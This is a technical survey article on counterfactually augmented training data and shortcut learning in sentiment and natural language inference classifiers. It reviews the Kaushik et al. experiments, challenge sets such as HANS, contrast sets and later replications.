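# Counterfactually augmented data and the robustness of language models when shortcuts stop working

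## Shortcuts, challenge sets and counterfactual edits

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is language-model training data that pairs original examples with copies edited just enough to change the correct label. For example, a negative film review is paired with a positive one that uses nearly the same words. Researchers proposed the technique as a remedy for shortcut learning, in which models learn cues that predict the label in one dataset, then fail on text where those cues no longer work. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried it on film reviews and sentence pairs in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, and others have since applied it to hate speech, clinical notes and the models that score chatbots' answers. Results vary considerably by task, partly because of how the experimenters measured success.

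Most of the early experiments rely on fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and trains it further on labelled examples of a single task. The usual choices are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its retrained variant RoBERTa. In sentiment classification, the model labels a review as positive or negative, so "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" should be labelled negative. In natural language inference (NLI), the input is two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must classify whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and leaves "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" open.

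### Two shortcuts in inference data

The two standard NLI datasets, SNLI and the more varied MultiNLI, contain shortcuts because of how people wrote them. Crowdworkers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. For example, given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI and 54% of MultiNLI correctly, while always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. The classifier could not have done this by inference, because it never saw the premises.

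*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that 14,671 of the 206,175 pairs in a MultiNLI training set contain a negation word. Of those, 11,158 (76%) are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) split the same data into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Their fine-tuned BERT classified 82.5% of test pairs correctly overall, but only 65.7% in its worst group. The overall average hides this gap because so few pairs contain a negation word without being contradictions.

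Word overlap is the other shortcut. Annotators asked to write an entailed hypothesis often delete words from the premise, so a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words is usually entailed. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support the assumption that a hypothesis is entailed if all its words are in the premise, and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 may do little to discourage the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (e.g. premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"). A model can label those pairs correctly by keeping the first shortcut and adding a second one for negation.

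### Why ordinary training keeps the shortcut

A shortcut is a link between a feature of the text and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A robust feature is a part of the text whose relation to the label stays the same across datasets. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples, regardless of whether the model gets them right through shortcuts or robust features.

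Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, make the point with a linear model. A minimal version has a label *y* that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one robust feature and one shortcut feature. In the training data, each feature equals *y* plus its own independent noise of variance 1. Least-squares regression gives both features a weight of one third, because they are statistically interchangeable in the training data. The model gets about 92% of such examples right, compared with 84% for one that ignores the shortcut. If the shortcut reverses at test time, so that it equals −*y* plus noise, the two features' signals cancel and accuracy falls to 50%.

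When several rules predict the labels equally well, more data from the same source won't distinguish between them, and neither will a test set from that source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example with pictures of stars and moons, where the shape, the number of white pixels and the position of the object all predicted the label. A standard network learned to use position, but all three rules worked equally well on test pictures that followed the same pattern.

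### What "spurious" means

Researchers usually call such a link a "spurious correlation", but they disagree somewhat about what makes one spurious. Kaushik and colleagues take a causal view, in which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the right label. For example, replacing "horror" with "comedy" in a hostile review leaves it hostile, but replacing "dreadful" with "delightful" may not.

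On this view, the feature and the label are linked because a third factor influences both. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) imagine a classifier that reads clinical notes from several hospitals and predicts a diagnosis. One hospital sees the condition more often, perhaps because it specialises in it, and opens every note with its own boilerplate. The boilerplate then predicts the diagnosis without causing the condition, and the link disappears at a new hospital.

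Negation fits this definition badly. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that nobody could determine the label of "The differential will not grow" without knowing that it contains "not". They define a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, taken over examples that have both the feature and the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, taken over examples that have neither. A director's name in a film review is low on both, while negation and word overlap are high on necessity and low on sufficiency. So a good NLI model has to use "not", but it shouldn't treat the word as enough to determine the label. This seems right, and it means that ignoring the shortcut is too crude a goal for negation and word overlap,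 the two best-studied shortcuts in the field.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) use a stricter definition in *Competency Problems*. They count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a good review, because a competent reader gets the sentiment from how words combine. They also show why such correlations are hard to avoid. Suppose someone assembling a dataset discards negative examples containing "amazing" with probability *r* and draws again. The share of positive labels among examples with "amazing" then approaches 1/(2 − *r*), or two thirds when *r* = 0.5, and collecting more examples doesn't remove the correlation. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) compares this definition with the causal one. The stricter definition suits a dataset meant to test understanding, but it is less useful for predicting which cues will fail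 on new text, since "amazing" will still be a fair sign of a good review.

### Tests that take the shortcut away

A challenge set is a test set built so that a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) notes that papers often call these sets "adversarial datasets" or "attacks". Designers built the tests described here to target a shortcut, without searching for inputs that fool a particular model, and any model can be tested on them.

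HANS, the challenge set of McCoy and colleagues, tests whether models rely on word overlap to judge entailment. It covers three versions of this shortcut, which assume that a premise entails any sentence made from its words, any unbroken sequence of its words, or any complete clause inside it. For each version, they wrote five sentence templates where the assumption gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. A typical item has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word in the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the hypothesis doesn't follow. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, in equal numbers, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores near 100% on one half and near 0% on the other, for an overall score of about 50%,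 the same as guessing.

That lopsided pattern is good evidence of the shortcut, because difficulty alone would cause errors in both halves, as it did for online workers, who got 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right. A middling score is harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the non-entailments right in HANS but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailments in MultiNLI. HANS often uses passives and adverbs like "probably" in constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so part of the failure may be due to unfamiliar grammar. A high score can also mislead if the model has trained on similar items. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data but held back the passives that do entail their hypotheses, BERT got 0% of those right, probably because it had learned that a passive premise signals non-entailment.

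For negation, the standard challenge set is one of the NLI Stress Tests. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) appended "and false is not true" to the hypothesis of every pair in MultiNLI's development set. For example, the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" is paired with "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". The correct label is still entailment, because adding a statement that is always true doesn't change whether the premise entails the hypothesis. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will change its answer.

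A model might also fail the negation test simply because the added words make the sentence strange. When Naik and colleagues added "and true is true", which contains no negation, all six of their models still lost accuracy, though less. Only the extra loss on the negation test points to negation in particular. A failure also does not show that a model is incapable of handling negation. Liu and colleagues gave models a little further training on challenge items to see whether the weakness lay in the model or in its original training data. For ESIM, an NLI model from before BERT, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap on the negation test without hurting its performance on ordinary pairs. They attributed the original failure to a gap in the training data. That is plausible, but the model could also have learned from those 100 examples to ignore the five-word ending they all share.

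A contrast set groups an example from a dataset's test set with slightly edited versions of it. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts on each dataset make the edits by hand, usually so that the right answer changes. In one film review, "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" becomes "creates a deep connection with the audience", and the label changes from negative to positive. Most of the surrounding text stays the same, along with any shortcut in it.

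The natural score for such groups is consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets every member right. It is much stricter than accuracy: a model that always answers "positive" gets half the examples in a set of flipped pairs right but has a consistency of zero. On film reviews, a fine-tuned BERT scored 93.8% on the original test, 84.2% on the edited reviews and 77.8% on consistency. People scored about 94% on both originals and edits, so the edits had not simply made the reviews harder. Gardner and colleagues note that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that the model goes wrong close to a particular example, while passing shows only that it handled the edits someone thought of. The same caution applies to the other tests.

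The simplest of these tests is the out-of-domain test, which keeps the task the same but takes the text from another source. A model fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews might have to classify tweets or Amazon reviews of kitchen appliances. Because nobody designs the items around a shortcut, the test is closer to what users would encounter, but the result is harder to explain. Accuracy can fall because a shortcut stopped working or because the vocabulary is new, and it can hold up because the shortcut also works on the new text. SNLI and MultiNLI have different source texts, but crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both under nearly the same instructions, and negation is associated with contradiction in both. A model trained on one may keep its accuracy on the other while still relying on "not" to predict contradiction.

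### Edits that flip the label and edits that keep it

CAD applies the idea of the contrast set to training data. Kaushik and colleagues gave crowdworkers a review and asked them to edit it so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The original is the seed example and the edited copy is the revised example. In a review containing "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The worker left "sports" in place, so the word now appears in both a negative and a positive review.

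The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose 100 reviews in the training set contain the word "horror", and 70 of them are negative. Workers have no reason to touch the word, since changing a film's genre doesn't change anyone's opinion of it. Each negative review yields a positive copy with "horror" still in it, and the other way round:

| Reviews containing "horror" | Positive | Negative |
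|---|---|---|
| Seed examples | 30 | 70 |
| Revised examples | 70 | 30 |
| Together | 100 | 100 |

The word no longer predicts the label, whatever the original split was. In the film-review data, a linear classifier that had treated "horror" as a mark of a bad review stopped doing so once it was also trained on the revised copies. "Worst" still predicts bad reviews, because workers delete it when they turn a bad review into a good one. In the two-feature model above, an edit that moves only the robust feature to the other class changes the weights from one third each to one half for the robust feature and zero for the shortcut.

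The method works without anyone having to name the shortcut, which is a large part of its appeal. But it balances every word the editors leave alone across the labels, including words that do bear on the label but that they didn't need to change. The balance also depends on what they edit. In the NLI data, some workers kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise to fit each of the other two labels. Each of these hypotheses then appears once with every label, so a "not" in it doesn't help predict the label. Other workers rewrote the hypothesis. One of them turned the contradiction "The man has no glasses" into the entailment "The man wears glasses", so in that pair "no" still appears only with contradiction, and the shortcut still works.

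A second kind of counterfactual edit changes the misleading attribute and keeps the label. For the hospital classifier, an editor would rewrite a note in another hospital's style without changing the diagnosis. The model then sees the same diagnosis in both styles, and a developer can also add a training penalty for any difference between its predictions on the two versions. Feder and colleagues make the same distinction between tests. A sensitivity test makes a minimal change that flips the right answer, as contrast sets mostly do, and checks whether the model's answer changes too. In an invariance test, the change is irrelevant, like the appended tautologies, so the model's answer should stay the same.

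Label-keeping edits target the misleading attribute directly, but someone has to know in advance what that attribute is and be able to change it cleanly. The second condition is often harder to meet. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning an American text into a British one, where "colors" becomes "colours" but it is unclear whether "congress" should become "parliament". They also warn that either kind of edit can introduce a new shortcut, for instance when editors told to avoid negation all choose the same substitute.

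### Compared with what, and tested on what

The result of an experiment with CAD can depend on the choice of baseline. Kaushik and colleagues combined about 1,700 original reviews with a revised copy of each. A model trained on the combined set has both the edits and twice as much text as a model trained only on the originals. A size-matched baseline, trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews, removes the difference in the amount of text, but the comparison still doesn't show whether the edits were worth paying for. Workers took roughly five minutes to revise each review and earned 65 cents for it, while 50,000 labelled IMDb reviews were already freely available.

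The choice of test matters at least as much. Revised examples are an easy test for a model trained on revised examples, because the same pool of workers wrote both sets to the same instructions. Their editing also leaves detectable patterns. BERT could distinguish revised film reviews from originals 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Joshi and He call a test aligned when its edits are the same kind as those in training, such as swapping one word for another, and unaligned when they are a different kind, such as changing a number. A gain on an aligned test may only mean that the model has learned where editors tend to make changes. Unaligned edits, challenge sets and text from other sources are better tests of whether a model has stopped using the shortcut.

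## Movie reviews: the first results and a causal explanation

For the film-review half of their experiment, Kaushik and colleagues started with the 25,000 training reviews in the IMDb dataset and dropped the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable. They randomly chose about 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative, and hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Two workers revised each review. The researchers spent four weeks reading the revisions, rejected about 2% because they were spam or hadn't changed the review's sentiment, and randomly kept one revision of each original. That left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

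### What the workers changed

Kaushik and colleagues found eight common patterns among the edits:

| Pattern | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Recasting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | "realistic view" | "'realistic' (who are they kidding?) view" |
| Inserting a modifier | "landscape and setting" | "predictable landscape and setting" |
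| Replacing a modifier | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Changing the perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

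Several of these edits leave the original sentiment word in place. A classifier that only counts words may still label the revised review positive because it contains "fantastic". That error would come from failing to account for "supposed to be", which is a different problem from relying on a shortcut such as genre.

Two workers editing the same review rarely made the same changes. Of the positions that at least one of them changed, both changed only 25.5% on average. The overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. There was usually more than one way to reverse a review's sentiment, so a word that one worker left alone could still affect it.

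### Accuracy on originals and revised reviews

The experiment covered five types of model. Two of them ignore word order: a linear classifier called a support vector machine (SVM), and naive Bayes, which weights each word by how often it occurs in each class. A Bi-LSTM, an older kind of neural network, reads the words in sequence and in this case learned only from the reviews. The other two, BERT and a network built on word representations from a model called ELMo, had already learned from much larger bodies of text. The SVM, naive Bayes and BERT show the range of results, in percent correct:

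| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, revised | Naive Bayes, originals | Naive Bayes, revised | BERT, originals | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 50.9 | 88.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 91.2 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 82.4 | 48.2 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
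| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 84.3 | 42.8 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals, 1,700 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 85.2 | 48.4 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

An SVM trained on the original reviews does no better than guessing on the revised ones. It still associates the unedited words with the old label, as in the reversed-shortcut case of the two-feature model. Doubling the number of original reviews barely helps, but adding revised reviews to the training data raises accuracy on revised reviews to 87.3%.

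BERT had much less room to improve. Trained on originals alone, it already classified 82.2% of the revised reviews correctly, perhaps because the genre links in IMDb didn't hold in its pretraining text. Compared with the size-matched baseline, including revisions in the training data lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on originals and raised it by 9 points on revised reviews.

The gains shrink for some models when the revisions are a small part of the training data. In the "horror" example, where 70% of the originals were negative, adding 1,700 flipped copies to 19,000 originals would only lower the share to about 67%, whereas equal numbers would lower it to 50%. Naive Bayes depends directly on such counts, and its accuracy on revised reviews stayed below 50% when trained on the mixed set, compared with 91.2% when trained on equal numbers of each. The SVM improved to 76.2%, compared with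 87.3% with equal numbers. BERT did better, at 93.9%. This matters in practice because a developer with plenty of ordinary data is likely to add only a small number of revisions.

The high scores on revised reviews are probably partly due to the editing process that the training and test revisions share. An SVM trained on 1,700 revisions classifies 91.2% of revised reviews correctly, while one trained on 1,700 originals classifies only 80.0% of originals correctly. One likely reason is that workers often used the same few words. When they made a review positive, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing".

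Kaushik and colleagues also worry that BERT could do well on both tests while still using the shortcut. BERT can usually tell revised reviews from originals, so it could in principle learn that "horror" suggests a negative verdict in an original review and a positive one in a revised review. The SVM can't do this because it gives each word one fixed weight.

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) also tested on the contrast sets that experts had written for IMDb. They trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentence-level examples, either with or without crowdworkers' revisions among them, and averaged the results of 30 runs. Including the revisions raised accuracy on the experts' edits from 86.9% to 92.8%, and on the crowdworkers' own edits from 92.1% to 96.1%. So the benefit doesn't depend on the habits of one group of workers. But the experts also made small changes to IMDb reviews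 to flip the label, so the results provide little evidence of accuracy on ordinary text.

### Product reviews, restaurant reviews and tweets

The out-of-domain tests are better evidence, because a model gains nothing there by recognising edits. Kaushik and colleagues used Amazon reviews of products such as appliances, fashion and software, along with tweets and reviews from Yelp. In each cell below, the first figure is for the augmented model and the second is for its size-matched baseline:

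| Test | SVM | Naive Bayes | ELMo | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 77.1 / 74.7 | 82.6 / 66.9 | 78.4 / 79.1 | 82.7 / 65.9 | 85.1 / 80.0 |
| Twitter | 66.5 / 61.2 | 73.9 / 64.6 | 70.0 / 69.5 | 68.7 / 55.3 | 82.9 / 79.3 |
| Yelp | 87.6 / 81.8 | 89.6 / 77.5 | 87.2 / 82.0 | 86.2 / 78.0 | 89.4 / 85.3 |

The augmented model scores higher in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception is ELMo on Amazon, which loses 0.7 points, and ELMo gains only half a point on Twitter. The largest gains are for naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM, neither of which was pretrained.

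These test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, which can inflate the score of a model that favours the more common label. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) balanced the test sets in their follow-up paper, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, and compared four types of model, leaving out ELMo. The augmented models scored higher in all 12 comparisons. For BERT, the gain from augmentation was 3.3 points on Amazon, 10.2 on Twitter and 2.3 on Yelp.

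A later replication is much less favourable. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, trained BERT ten times on each kind of data, again with equal amounts of text. They got these average accuracies:

| Test | Originals only | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Twitter | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| Yelp | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 82.6 | 85.7 |

BERT's average gain on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp was 4.3 points in the 2019 results and 0.2 points here, mostly because the baseline improved. On Amazon, for example, the model trained only on originals went from 80.0% to 86.4%, while the augmented model went from 85.1% to 86.4%. Better training of the baseline or differences between the test sets could explain this. Even the remaining gain on Twitter is uncertain, because the augmented model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across runs.

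RoBERTa shows a similar pattern. In Qiu and colleagues' runs, the revisions raised its score by 2.0 points on Twitter and 1.4 on Amazon but lowered it by 1.8 on Yelp. Howard and colleagues found changes of +2.4, +1.5 and −0.2 on the same three sources. For models with extensive pretraining, the revisions probably add a point or two on unedited text, though they may lower the score on Yelp. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Yelp is closer to the training data. If so, some of the shortcuts learned from IMDb may still work there, and a model that stops using them becomes less accurate. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews, which would be useless for kitchen appliances but might still hold for audiobooks.

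The 2019 out-of-domain comparison covers only models trained on 3,400 reviews, so it also leaves open whether the revisions were worth their cost.

### Why a model would use genre at all

The 2020 paper tries to explain why CAD works, starting from why a model would use an irrelevant feature in the first place. Suppose a hidden factor *z*, say a film's production quality, influences both how favourable a review's wording is (*x*₁) and which genre the film belongs to (*x*₂). Only the wording determines the label *y*. In linear form:

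*x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁

*x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂

*y* = *ax*₁ + *u*ᵧ

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants and the *u* terms are independent random noise. If a model measures the wording exactly, least-squares regression gives the wording a weight of *a* and genre a weight of zero. Genre still correlates with the label, but it adds no information once the model has the wording.

Now suppose the model receives only a noisy measurement of the wording, *x*₁ plus noise of variance *v*. Genre becomes useful because it is evidence about *z*, and so about the part of the wording that the noise obscures. If *a*, *b*, *c* and all the other variances equal 1, the weights are 3/(3 + 2*v*) for wording and *v*/(3 + 2*v*) for genre. With *v* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and with *v* = 3 both are one third. As *v* grows, the weight on wording approaches zero and the weight on genre approaches one half.

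Adding noise to genre has the opposite effect, as long as the wording is noisy too. At *v* = 1, adding noise of variance 3 to genre reduces its weight from 0.2 to 0.07 and raises the weight on wording from 0.6 to 0.64.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents the meaning of a review's words imperfectly, and that this has an effect similar to measurement error, even though the words themselves are recorded without error.

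In this model, creating CAD means setting the wording by hand. An editor reverses *x*₁ whatever the value of *z*, which removes the correlation between genre and the label. Genre then gets zero weight, even if the wording is still measured with noise. This result depends on the assumption that editors change everything that determines the label, which Joshi and He drop in their own linear model.

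Kaushik and colleagues also consider the reverse case, where the reviewer's opinion causes the wording. A model then gives genre some weight even without measurement noise. But more noise on the wording still shifts weight towards genre, and editing still breaks the link.

They acknowledge that this is speculative. They concede a gap between "messy unstructured data" and the neatly separated features in their equations, and they don't claim that the model fully accounts for CAD. They defend the model as a useful abstraction that suggests experiments.

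### Replacing words with noise

The experiment based on this causal model treats the words that workers edited as the wording and the words they left alone as the genre. Replacing edited words with random ones should then make a classifier rely more on shortcuts, and so reduce its accuracy more on other kinds of text than on IMDb. Replacing unedited words should reduce accuracy on IMDb but reduce it less on other kinds of text, or even improve it.

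Kaushik and colleagues tested this on the 1,707 original training reviews, without adding the revised copies. They replaced anywhere from none to all of the edited words, or of the unedited ones, then trained each classifier and averaged five runs. These are the accuracies at the two extremes:

| Classifier and test | No words replaced | All edited words replaced | All unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
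| SVM, IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| SVM, Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 |
| SVM, Twitter | 62.5 | 50.1 | 66.4 |
| BERT, IMDb | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| BERT, Twitter | 76.4 | 52.6 | 58.7 |

The SVM behaves as predicted. When it learns only from the unedited words, it still gets 76.7% of IMDb reviews right, but it is close to guessing on Yelp. When it learns only from the edited words, which are a minority of each review, it does better on all three outside sources than it did with the full text. The SVM that learns only from unedited words gets 17.1% of revised reviews right, so it gives about five in six the label of the original. Some of the unedited words may be sentiment words that the worker didn't need to change, but they can't be very general ones, or they would have helped on Yelp.

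It is unclear how strong this shortcut is. In 2019, the group deleted the edited words from the training reviews instead of replacing them, and the SVM then classified only 57.8% of the originals correctly. The two papers also report different accuracies for the SVM after ordinary training on the 1,707 originals, 80.0% in one and 87.8% in the other, so comparisons within each paper are safer than comparisons between them.

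BERT's results support only half of the prediction. Replacing the edited words lowers its accuracy by 18.4 points on IMDb and 31.4 on Yelp, as expected. Replacing the unedited words lowers it by 16.1 points on IMDb, 13.6 on Yelp, 14.4 on Amazon and 17.7 on Twitter, so the drop is similar on all four datasets. Accuracy rises slightly on Yelp and Amazon when up to 30% of the unedited words are random, but the gains disappear with more noise. BERT interprets words in context, and a review that is mostly random words gives it little context to use. That may be why its results fit the linear model less well than the SVM's do, but it also means the clearest support for the theory comes from the kind of classifier most similar to the theory's own linear model.

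The group ran a similar test on NLI pairs in which annotators had marked at least ten words as relevant to the label. BERT lost more accuracy from noise on the marked words than on the unmarked ones, both on SNLI and on other test sets. The result is hard to interpret, because many of those pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones, so the same percentage of noise destroyed more of the text when it was applied to the marked words.

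Choosing which words to edit seems to need human judgement, or at least the automatic methods that Kaushik and colleagues tried did worse. One of these, gradient-based saliency, ranks words by how strongly small changes to them would affect a classifier's output. When they replaced all the words this method picked, BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell only from 83.7% to 82.7%. Replacing the words that workers had edited lowered it to 52.3%.

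Annotators may be able to identify the relevant words by highlighting them, without rewriting the reviews. In an older set of film reviews, annotators had highlighted the passages that showed the reviewer's opinion. Replacing those passages cut the Yelp accuracy of Longformer, a model for long texts, from 88.6% to 62.2%. Replacing everything else cut it to 84.7%, although this is described as a gain in the paper's text. Highlights are cheaper to collect than rewritten reviews, but it is less obvious how to train a neural network on them. Rewritten reviews can go straight into the training set.

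### Automatic rewriting

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether software could replace the workers. They used four style-transfer systems, which rewrite a sentence to reverse its sentiment while trying to keep its content, and added the output to the original reviews. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews was between 61.8% and 78.4% with these rewrites, compared with 83.3% with the workers' revisions and 80.0% with 3,400 original reviews. The workers' revisions led to higher accuracy in all 48 comparisons, which covered four systems, four types of classifier and three test sets.

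The paper says that the automatic rewrites "often" beat the same amount of original data, but by its own figures they did so in only 8 of the 48 cases, six of them on Twitter. For most classifiers, ordinary reviews were the better choice. The rewriting systems were also at a disadvantage because they processed one sentence at a time and cut off anything beyond 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the reassembled reviews were missing parts of their longer sentences.

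Kaushik and colleagues take the comparison as a hint that human feedback is valuable. The result is evidence that bad edits are worse than none, but a better system might not need a human. Two years later, Howard and colleagues generated opposite-sentiment reviews with GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. These worked about as well as the crowdworkers' revisions when tested on Amazon and Yelp, but not on Twitter.

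## Inference and yes/no questions: edited examples against the same amount of new data

Unlike a film review, an NLI example has two texts, and an editor can change either one. For the NLI half of their experiment, Kaushik and colleagues randomly drew 1,750 training pairs from SNLI, with equal numbers of each label, and collected four revisions of every pair. Two revisions changed the hypothesis, one to fit each of the other two labels, and two changed the premise in the same way.

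In one pair, the premise describes a woman who "crouches on the banks of a river while washing dishes". The hypothesis "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" was neutral, and a worker made it an entailment by deleting "while camping". In another pair, a worker edited the premise, changing "elderly woman" to "elderly person". The hypothesis, "There is an elderly woman in a crowd", stayed the same, so the label changed from entailment to neutral.

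Three other workers checked the label of each new pair, and the researchers decided cases where they disagreed. The researchers kept a seed only if it had valid revisions of all four kinds, and discarded about 9% of the data as a result. That left 1,666 seeds and 6,664 revisions for training, or about 8,300 pairs.

### Revised premises and revised hypotheses

Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on different parts of this data and on ordinary SNLI pairs. These are the results, in percent correct:

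| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses | All revised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 seeds | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
| 3,300 revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 58.2 |
| 3,300 revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 | 57.2 |
| Seeds and all revisions (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

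The augmented model got 67.1% of the revised pairs right, compared with 55.4% for the size-matched baseline and 64.3% for a model trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs. On original pairs, the augmented model scored 4.3 points lower than the size-matched baseline.

Nearly all the gain comes from the revised premises, where the augmented model is 20 points ahead of the baseline. On revised hypotheses it is only 3.5 points ahead, and the model trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs beats both. This fits with the use of shortcuts in the hypothesis, which fail when only the premise changes but can still give the right answer when a worker rewrites the hypothesis.

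Training on one kind of revision did little to improve accuracy on the other. BERT trained only on revised hypotheses got 47.4% of the revised premises right, 7.7 points more than when trained on the seeds alone but far below the 66.3% it reached when trained on revised premises. On revised hypotheses, BERT did worse when trained only on revised premises than when trained on the seeds (50.1% against 59.5%).

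As with the film reviews, the same pool of workers edited the training and test pairs. But BERT was much worse at telling revised text from originals here. Always guessing "revised" is right 66.7% of the time in this test, and BERT scored 64.8% on premises and 69.7% on hypotheses. The augmented model is therefore less likely to have learned one set of cues for originals and another for revisions.

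### How much the hypothesis gives away

Kaushik and colleagues also trained a Bi-LSTM on the hypotheses alone, to see how well it could still predict the label. With 500,000 ordinary pairs it got 69.0% of the original test pairs right, and with the augmented data only 44.0%. Much of that drop is due to the smaller training set. With 8,300 ordinary pairs the network scored 60.2%, so the fair comparison is between 60.2% and 44.0%. Guessing would score about 35%.

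The design of the data makes some drop inevitable. Three of the five versions of each training pair have the same hypothesis, each with a different label. A network that sees only the hypothesis has to give all three the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. The same is true at test time, so higher accuracy on originals means lower accuracy on revised premises. If the network gets 69% of the originals right, it gets both revised premises wrong for those pairs and one of the two right for the other 31%. That predicts an accuracy of 15.5% on revised premises, and the measured accuracy was 15.4%.

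The fall to 44.0% is therefore a fact about the training data. A model that sees both sentences could still rely on the hypothesis, for example when the premise is hard to interpret. BERT's 20-point gain on revised premises is better evidence that it relies on the hypothesis less, because a model that used only the hypothesis would do worse than guessing on that test. But that evidence comes from SNLI and from the same kind of edit that BERT had trained on.

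### Testing on other text

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the missing out-of-domain test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 augmented pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs and the 1,700 seeds. To reduce the role of chance, they drew five samples of ordinary pairs and trained 20 models in each round, varying the random seed and training settings. They tested the models on MultiNLI's 20,000 validation pairs, whose premises come from ten sources.

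The median augmented model did no better on MultiNLI than the median model trained on ordinary pairs, but it did better than the models trained on the seeds alone.

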